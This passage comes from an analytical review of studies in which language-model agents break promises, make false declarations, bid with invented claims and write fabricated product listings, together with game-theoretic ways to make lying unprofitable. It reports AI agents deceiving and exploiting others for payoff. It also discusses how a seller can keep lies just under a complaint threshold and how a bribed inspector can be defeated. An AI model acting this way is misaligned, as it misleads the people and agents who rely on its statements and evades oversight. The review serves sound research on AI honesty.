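Shi and colleagues conclude from the difference between 72.9% and 38.4% that most models are less willing to gain at the group's expense. But much of this difference may come from how they count opportunities. In the earlier Weakest Link example, a player has announced 5 and the lowest announcement is 3. Dropping to 2 would earn the player 2 instead of the −1 it gets by keeping its word, but would lower the group's minimum, so the case counts as an opportunity for a selfish deviation. A model that drops to 3 earns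 more than it would by dropping to 2 and hurts nobody, so it appears to have passed up a chance to be selfish.

This problem doesn't arise in Public Goods or the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a restaurant bill equally, because the only profitable deviations there are selfish. The models took about 70% of the opportunities for such deviations, close to the win-win rate, so they don't seem to have been much more reluctant to break a promise when doing so hurt others.

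#### Whether anyone was deceived

Shi and colleagues tested whether a model treats a promise attributed to it as a reason to act. They call every mismatch between announcement and action a lie, but the models hadn't chosen their announcements and no other agents received them, so the experiment couldn't involve deception in the usual sense. The researchers argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. It could also plausibly keep its own, since it may give less weight to a line in a prompt than to a statement it has just made.

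Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the short explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. About half didn't mention the announcement. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. The researchers take this as a sign that models mostly maximise their payoffs without considering the promise, rather than deliberately deceiving anyone.

The explanations are weak evidence for this, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and a model may have considered its promise without mentioning it. A model's explanation can also contradict its action. In one published example, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch no fish and argued for keeping that promise, but its recorded catch was five.

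### Promises the models chose themselves

In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own announcements and play the same six games repeatedly. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, saw everyone's announcements and then acted. Afterwards it learned what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them. The ratings became part of its next prompt.

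The table gives results for groups of five copies of the same model, which played 20 series of ten rounds. The first figure is the share of promises that the agents broke. The figure in brackets is the share of those broken promises for which the agent had already written a different action in its private plan from the one it announced.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
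| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% (–) | 25% (75%) |

(The Tragedy of the Commons is the fishing game. In El Farol Bar, going out pays only if fewer than half of the players go.)

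No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama broke 10% of its promises in the fishing game and nearly all in El Farol Bar. Claude kept every promise in Weakest Link but broke most in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

The private plans help distinguish lies from changes of mind. Most of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma were closer to changes of mind, since its planned action differed from the announced one in only 4% of them.

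An agent's private plan is also text that the model generates, so, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it may not reflect the computation that produces the action. The prompt may also have encouraged agents to plan a mismatch, because they had to state their intended action and their public message separately. An agent that didn't have to write a plan might have announced something different.

#### Changes over ten rounds

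In several of the games, the agents broke fewer promises as they gained experience. Claude broke all its promises in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In Public Goods, the share of promises broken fell over the ten rounds from 97% to 5% for GPT and from 100% to 8% for Claude, but stayed near 90% for Llama. In Weakest Link, it fell from 57% to 11% for GPT and from 72% to 10% for Llama. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT's rate rose from 10% to 33%.

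Agents that became more honest didn't necessarily cooperate more. By the last round of Public Goods, the GPT agents earned 5.03 on average, barely more than the 5 they would have earned if nobody gave anything. They had mostly learned to admit that they would keep their tokens. The Claude agents' average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07. Players who give an average of x tokens each earn an average of 5 + x/2, so the Claude agents were giving about two tokens each by the end.

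### Broken promises that exploit nobody

GPT and Llama broke almost all their promises in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite ways. In this game, five players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish therefore adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill, which leaves them 3.8 better off whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each gets a net benefit of 2, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

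In the all-GPT groups, every agent earned 2 in every round, which means they all ordered the expensive dish every time. Their false promises to order the cheap dish didn't change what the other agents ordered. Even if an agent had believed the promises, it would have earned the most by ordering the expensive dish.

Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish, which was the selfish choice, and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average, almost the full benefit of cooperation. By ordering the cheap dish, each agent gave up 3.8 and saved each of the others 1.2, so these broken promises didn't exploit anyone and don't meet a definition of deception that requires the sender to benefit. A count of broken promises still gives GPT and Llama nearly the same score.

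Groups that mix models are more likely to contain a victim. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders a cheap dish when others promise to, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

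False promises may not be the cause of Llama's losses. Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when the other Llama agents had announced the expensive one, so they may choose it regardless of what they hear. In the group with four Claude agents, Llama's order matched their announcements only 55% of the time. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, they earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents. One could test this by changing only what Llama's partners announce and checking whether its orders change.

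### Declaring an attack

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a longer game among 20 copies of GPT-5-mini. Each agent builds up industry and military forces, and each turn it can attack one neighbour and seize some of its industry. Everyone loses if the agents use up a shared natural resource. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore this resource, when they could only slow its decline.

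In most versions, agents told their neighbours whom they would attack in the next turn, if anyone. Some prompts included a line allowing the agents to lie. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did next. The share of false declarations was 44% without that line and 65% with it.

The prompt behind the 44% figure left out permission to lie but didn't forbid it, so the agents weren't breaking a rule against lying. The figure also includes any changes of plan, since an agent that meant to attack but changed its mind after finding its target better defended would count as having lied. The rise to 65% is harder to explain by changing circumstances, because the rules of the game stayed the same.

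Most of the false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent threatened to attack but didn't, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than its declared target. When agents were allowed to lie, diversions rose from 17% to 34% of all declarations. Betrayals, in which an agent declared peace and then attacked, made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations, and Bhandary and colleagues infer that the agents tended to avoid them.

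Deception is better measured by how often agents broke their promises of peace than by betrayals as a share of all declarations. If agents had promised peace in only 2% of their declarations and broken every promise, that share would still have been just 2%.

A larger share of agents survived in groups with permission to lie. When agents had no record of their neighbours' past honesty, survival rose from 26% to 40% with permission to lie, although the number of attacks also rose slightly. When agents had such records, survival rose from 32% to 47%. False declarations may have protected some agents, for example by deterring attacks, but the experiment didn't test this.

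### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents that could learn from a previous attempt competed for a client's contract. Each knew its own real skills, costs and timelines, but the client saw only what the bidders said about themselves. As in the advice game, false claims here are lies about a state of the world rather than about a future action. GPT-4o played the client and, in a separate role, compared the bidders' claims with the facts.

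After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once, but its weights didn't change. The researchers tried this with six models in 50 scenarios. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention deception and the agents received no guidance on how to improve.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|
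| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |

The agents won about six times as often after revising their instructions. The average share of their turns that included false claims also rose from 48% to 63%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by deceiving more effectively.

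However, the agents almost always lost before the revision, even though most sessions already contained a false claim by then. The agents may also have learned to write better proposals after seeing their opponent's bid and the result. One could test how much the lies contributed by removing the false claims from the revised bids and showing those bids to the client again.

The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty. Under this guidance, Gemini won every contract. It also made more false claims per session (more than five, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance), although fewer of its turns contained them. Since these agents were not honest, we can't tell from their results whether honesty would have been enough to win.

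Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that a population using it could resist rival strategies. A single revision can't establish this. The client, GPT-4o, also had no chance to adapt, because it judged each set of bids without learning which earlier bidders had lied. A client that could check its contractors' work might stop believing false bids.

### The missing common-interest control

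In both promise-game studies, the prompt included an instruction for agents to maximise their own payoff but none to keep their word, so an agent that breaks a promise for a higher payoff is following its instructions. The results may not apply to agents that are also instructed to be honest or to consider the interests of others.

None of the four studies includes a game in which all agents receive the same reward. Weakest Link comes closest, because every player does best when all make the full effort. When the models chose their own announcements, they broke an average of 13% of their promises in Weakest Link and 44% in Public Goods. Both games have six possible actions, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference, which is consistent with agents breaking more promises when they can gain at others' expense.

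But Weakest Link isn't a common-interest game, since the cost of a player's effort is deducted only from that player's earnings. If one player chooses 2 and the rest choose 5, that player earns 2 and the others earn −4. If all choose 1, each earns 1. The player that chose 2 prefers the first outcome, while the others prefer the second. The two games also have different rules, and one may be easier for a model to understand.

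A control would need to change only the payoffs. In Public Goods, for example, each player could receive the group's average payoff. If all five players give 5 tokens, each still gets 7.5. If one gives nothing, each gets (11 + 4 × 6)/5 = 7, so the player that breaks its promise now loses 0.5.

Without such a control, we can't tell how many of the broken promises come from a conflict of interest. Models may also break promises because they misunderstand the rules, calculate badly, distrust the other players or give little weight to what they have announced. GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its promises in the first round of Weakest Link. Its agents averaged 0.62 over the ten rounds, but could have earned 5 if they had all made the full effort.

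Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied the conflict of interest while keeping the task the same, but their senders reported a number and made no promises. A conflict of interest couldn't explain why agents break promises in Public Goods if they broke just as many in the shared-reward version, but it would explain most of this behaviour if the rate there fell nearly to zero.

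## When honesty pays although interests still conflict

A designer who can't make two agents want the same thing may still be able to make lying unprofitable. In the advice game with k = 1, if the receiver believes the sender, the sender gains 1 by calling a Bad offer "Good" and nothing by calling it "Bad". If the environment penalizes a false "Good" by more than 1 on average, the sender does better to report honestly, even though it would still like the receiver to accept every offer.

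### Fines

Suppose an inspector catches one in five of the lies that the receiver accepts, and fines the sender F each time. A lie earns the sender 1 − 0.2F on average, so the sender does better by being honest if F is above 5. This assumes that the inspector never fines an honest sender, that the sender can't make its lies harder to catch, and that the fine is subtracted from the reward the sender learns from.

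A fine that is slightly too small achieves nothing in this game. At F = 4, a lie that the receiver accepts still earns the sender 0.2, so the sender says "Good" about every offer. A receiver that knows this declines them all, as it would without the fine.

Mistaken fines reduce what honest senders earn. An honest sender earns 1 on each accepted Good offer. If the inspector also fines 5% of true "Good" reports, a fine of 6 reduces that by 0.3 on average. If it fines 20% of "Good" reports, whether true or false, the sender loses an average of 1.2 each time it says "Good", which is more than the 1 it could earn, so it stops saying it.

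*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only buyers' complaints, some of them mistaken. When the models competed for sales under an instruction to be honest, they still invented 63% to 80% of the features they added. The researchers designed a penalty that lowered a seller's reputation, and therefore its sales, only when complaints exceeded a threshold slightly above the normal rate of mistaken ones. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a strong flat one.

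The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They invented much less only when a drop in a model's score also triggered a note with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. When this note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the invented share fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A generic note sent at the same times had almost no effect. Every model that received the specific note had also lost sales, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the wording. Unlike a reinforcement learner, the models had fixed weights, so they could respond to a penalty only through what they read.

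A seller that knows the rule can lie as often as possible while keeping complaints under the limit. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead about 2% of buyers in their standard setting, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The rule fails to deter lying when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, as happens with any lie that buyers never discover.

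#### Who pays the inspector

An inspector may have interests of its own and accept a bribe. Suppose the fine is 6 and the inspector earns 2 for each lie it reports. When it catches the sender lying, both gain if the sender pays it 3 to keep quiet. With a 0.2 chance of being caught, a lie then costs the sender only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so lying is profitable again.

To prevent this, the inspector has to earn more than 5 for each report, since it would then refuse any bribe small enough to leave lying profitable for the sender. But unless somebody can check its accusations, an inspector that earns this much also gains by accusing honest senders, so it has a motive to lie too.

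### Repeated dealings

The receiver can also punish a lie by refusing to believe the sender again. Suppose the two meet repeatedly, with one offer per round, and let δ be the sender's discount factor, the present value of a reward of 1 in the next round. δ can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

An honest sender earns 0.4 per offer on average, so its future earnings are worth

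0.4δ + 0.4δ² + 0.4δ³ + … = 0.4δ/(1 − δ).

When the offer is Bad, a lie gives the sender 1 now, but if the receiver never accepts again, the sender loses future payoffs worth 0.4δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as lying if that loss is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

This calculation assumes that the receiver discovers every lie before the next offer and never forgets it. In the advice game, the receiver can discover a lie from its own payoff, because it loses 1 when it accepts a Bad offer. If it discovers a lie only with probability q, the sender's expected loss is q times as large. The table shows how many more offers the sender must then expect for honesty to give it a higher payoff than lying.

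| Chance of discovering a lie | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Expected number of further offers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 50 |

Honesty also depends on how long the receiver remembers a lie. If it forgives a lie after refusing two offers, the sender loses at most 0.8, so lying is still worthwhile however patient the sender is. With δ = 0.9, the receiver has to refuse four offers to deter lying. It may forgive sooner, because it also loses 0.4 for every offer on which it could have had honest advice. A sender that expects this has less reason to be honest.

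For a learning agent, the discount factor is a setting in the training algorithm. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, found that agents in another signalling game learned the expected strategies most often with a discount factor of 0.1. At that setting, a sender in the advice game would value all its future honest earnings at about 0.04, far too little to outweigh a gain of 1 from lying. To learn honesty, the sender also has to experience the loss of trust during training and observe enough of the past to connect that loss with its lie.

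#### Last rounds and new names

If both agents know which offer is the last, the sender loses nothing by lying about it, so the receiver ignores that report. The sender then has no trust to protect when reporting on the offer before, so it has no reason to be honest there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier offer.

Uncertainty about the sender can stop this unravelling. *The Confidence Game* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1982 by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a player imitates another type to build a reputation, and to a 1985 model by Sobel, in which a sender may be more honest to gain credibility. Suppose half the senders are aligned with the receiver, and there are two offers, the second with double the payoffs of the first. An opposed sender that lies about a Bad first offer gains 1 and loses the receiver's trust. If it tells the truth,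 the receiver still can't distinguish it from an aligned sender and will believe it about the second offer, where a lie is worth 2. So it reports honestly the first time and lies the second, when more is at stake.

A sender that can return under a new name loses little when the receiver stops trusting its old one. The receiver can respond by ignoring the first few reports from every newcomer. With δ = 0.9, it would again have to ignore four reports, and honest newcomers would face the same delay.

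Records of past behaviour may help language model agents too. Bhandary and colleagues conclude from their game of attacks and declarations that records make lies less effective. Their survival figures don't clearly support this, because allowing agents to lie raised survival about as much with records as without them.

#### Cheap talk between language models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested whether messages make repeated play steadier. Pairs of small language models played ten rounds of a two-action game without knowing the number of rounds. In half the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message to the other before acting. The study covered four models, four games and six descriptions of the situation, such as business or international relations. For each combination, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without, for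 a total of 19,200 pairs.

Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five. Both agents also chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose.

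These results concern steadiness rather than honesty, since the researchers didn't measure whether agents did what they had said. With messages, switching between actions fell by 45.8 points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 43.5 in Harmony, a game where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Because the drop was nearly as large in Harmony, where interests don't conflict, it probably didn't come from overcoming a conflict. Without messages, two of the models had alternated between actions in more than 90% of rounds, even in Harmony, so the messages may mostly have stopped this odd habit. Qwen, one of these two models, made somewhat steadier choices even when irrelevant text replaced its partner's message.

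### Signals that cost more when they are false

A sender can also make its message credible by adding a signal that would be too expensive to fake. Suppose the sender in the advice game can attach a guarantee to the message "Good" and must pay 1.2 if the offer turns out to be Bad. A false guarantee earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the sender guarantees only Good offers and never has to pay.

Acceptance is worth 1 to this sender in both states, so its messages can distinguish the states only if the cost of saying "Good" differs between them. If every "Good" message carried a fee of 1.2, the sender would stay silent about all offers, including Good ones, while a fee of 0.8 would leave it saying "Good" about everything.

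An equal cost can keep signals honest if the benefits differ. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed this with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after a dying soldier said to have given his water to another wounded man. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version in which a child is either needy or healthy and can beg for food at a cost c. The parent can't see the child's condition and either gives up the food or keeps it. Because they are related, each adds a fraction r of the other's payoff to its own.

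Suppose food is worth 0.9 to a needy child and 0.4 to a healthy one, the parent loses 0.4 by giving it up, and their relatedness, r, is 0.5. Feeding a needy child is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the parent, more than the 0.4 it loses. Feeding a healthy child is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the parent would rather keep the food. The healthy child still wants it, because it gains 0.4 and counts the parent's loss as 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. A needy child's net gain is 0.7. If a child loses between 0.2 and 0.7 by begging, only a needy child begs, and the parent can believe the begging.

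#### Must honesty be expensive?

In this example the honest child bears a cost of at least 0.2. Biologists long generalised from such cases to the handicap principle, which holds that signals must be costly to be honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an honest signaller's cost doesn't determine whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero or even negative, as long as a cheat would lose by sending the same signal. The guarantee in the advice game is a case where the cost is zero.

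In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested this with 196 students in Budapest. Signallers of high or low quality chose between two signals, and each earned 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them a resource. In one treatment, the stronger signal cost a low-quality signaller 1,500 forints, so faking quality lost them 300 forints even if it succeeded. A high-quality signaller received a 100-forint bonus for sending it, although the weaker signal would have paid 300. Honesty was very high when honest signallers received such a bonus. Across all nine treatments, the difference between the two types' costs affected honesty much more than what honest signallers paid.

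#### When the cost is too low

If begging reduces a child's payoff by only 0.1 in the parent and child example, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium, but begging can still convey some information. Suppose 30% of children are needy. In one equilibrium, every needy child begs, healthy ones beg about 11% of the time, and the parent feeds half of those that beg. A healthy child's expected gain from begging is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which equals the payoff it loses by begging. Four fifths of the begging children are needy, which leaves the parent indifferent between feeding them and refusing.

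Kane and Zollman call this a hybrid equilibrium. They simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen games that allowed full honesty and 1,000 that allowed the hybrid, running each game from 1,000 starting populations. Full honesty rarely evolved in almost half of the games that allowed it, and the hybrid was significantly more likely to evolve in the games that allowed it. The hybrid also evolved far more often than full honesty when they gave the child both a low-cost and a high-cost signal. Learners may therefore fail to reach an honest equilibrium even when it is stable.

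### Paying for each exaggeration

Fines and guarantees can stop a sender from lying in a game with two states. When the state can be any number, the sender can tell a very small lie, and a penalty that grows with the size of the lie does little to deter it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik adds such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's game, with its state x and sender bias b. A sender that claims the state is m loses an extra λ(m − x)², where λ sets how heavily lying is penalised. The penalty may come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying.

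If everyone reported honestly, a tiny exaggeration would cost almost nothing and still raise the receiver's action. Senders therefore exaggerate until a little more would cost as much as it gains. If m(x) is the claim made in state x, this happens when

λ(m − x)m′(x) = b,

where m′(x) is the rate at which the claim rises with the state.

When b = 0.1 and λ = 1, a sender in state 0.4 claims about 0.5. The receiver knows how much senders exaggerate, so it works out that the state is 0.4. If the sender had honestly claimed 0.4, the receiver would have inferred about 0.3. The sender accepts a penalty for exaggerating only to avoid being underestimated.

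Claims can't go above 1, which limits how far senders in high states can exaggerate. In this example, every sender in a state above about 0.86 claims 1, and the receiver responds with 0.93. In lower states, the receiver learns the exact state. Its average loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender also gains, with an average loss of about 0.019, including the penalty for lying, compared with 0.041 under cheap talk.

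Almost every claim in this equilibrium is literally false, but the receiver is far better informed than it would be without the penalty. Raising λ brings the claims closer to the truth, although for any finite λ some senders near the top still make the same claim as each other.

The model assumes that the receiver knows b and λ, both of which it needs to correct the claims. Receivers that take claims literally also limit exaggeration, much as a penalty for lying does, because exaggerating too much would push their actions beyond what the sender wants. A designer can also tailor the penalty to the sender. *Truth and Deception* finds that the best penalty is higher when the sender's information is more precise, because restraining false reports is then more beneficial.

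### Cooperation that depends on a signal

Some populations can sustain cooperation with cheap talk even when false signals go unpunished. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated 2,500 agents that mostly interacted with about four neighbours each. An agent first either signalled that it would cooperate or stayed silent. It then chose whether to give up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. Each of the eight possible strategies specified whether to signal, what to do if the partner signalled and what to do if the partner was silent. Agents tended to copy more successful neighbours, but sometimes adopted a random strategy instead.

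Cooperation was most common when about one update in 1,000 was random. With far fewer random changes, a population of silent defectors stayed that way. With far more, the changes broke up clusters of cooperators. Near the best rate, the population went through a cycle:

1. Agents that signal and cooperate only with other signallers spread among the silent defectors.
2. Agents that signal and cooperate with everyone replace them, because the model charges agents for more complex reasoning and these pay nothing.
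3. Silent agents that cooperate only with other silent agents exploit the signallers.
4. Silent defectors take over again.

Cooperation therefore keeps collapsing and returning. It failed almost completely when any agent could meet any other, since cooperators could no longer cluster, and random changes didn't help when the temptation to defect was strong. On networks where a few agents had very many neighbours, cooperation was already nearly complete, and random changes reduced it.

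The penalty for reasoning also works against deceptive agents that signal and then defect. Unconditional cooperators did best when the penalty was moderate, and Song and colleagues suggest that designers might impose a small computational penalty on complex decision rules to stabilise cooperation. This would help only if deception took more computation than honesty. An agent that always signals and always defects follows a very simple rule, yet the model penalises it for reasoning because its signal and its action don't match.

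### Sharing the reward

All these remedies leave the sender wanting the receiver to accept Bad offers, but reward sharing can remove that incentive. Suppose a designer adds w times the receiver's payoff to the sender's reward in the advice game. The sender then gets 1 − w when the receiver accepts a Bad offer. If w is above 1, the sender loses by lying, even if nobody could discover the lie, the two never meet again and there is no inspector. If w is 0.9, a believed lie still earns the sender 0.1, so the receiver again declines everything.

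If both agents receive the average of their two payoffs, an accepted Bad offer gives each of them (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Their interests no longer conflict, but the receiver also no longer has an incentive to reject Bad offers. This is a problem if the receiver works for a person who still bears the original loss of 1. Changing only the sender's reward avoids this problem.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trained reinforcement learners on the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which relatedness (r) is a form of reward sharing. With r = 0.5, the agent holding the resource learned to keep it in 97% of runs. With r = 0.8 and a much smaller loss from giving, it learned to give in 95% of runs, usually without needing a signal. They conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. But within each run the other agent was either always in need or never in need, so a signal could not convey any new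 information. A fair test would have to let the need vary from round to round.

Making the sender share the receiver's losses also requires access to the sender's training and a way to measure those losses. A company that trains an agent to sell its own products has little reason to add the buyer's losses to the agent's reward. A marketplace can fine or exclude that agent without changing its training, but only if someone discovers the lies.
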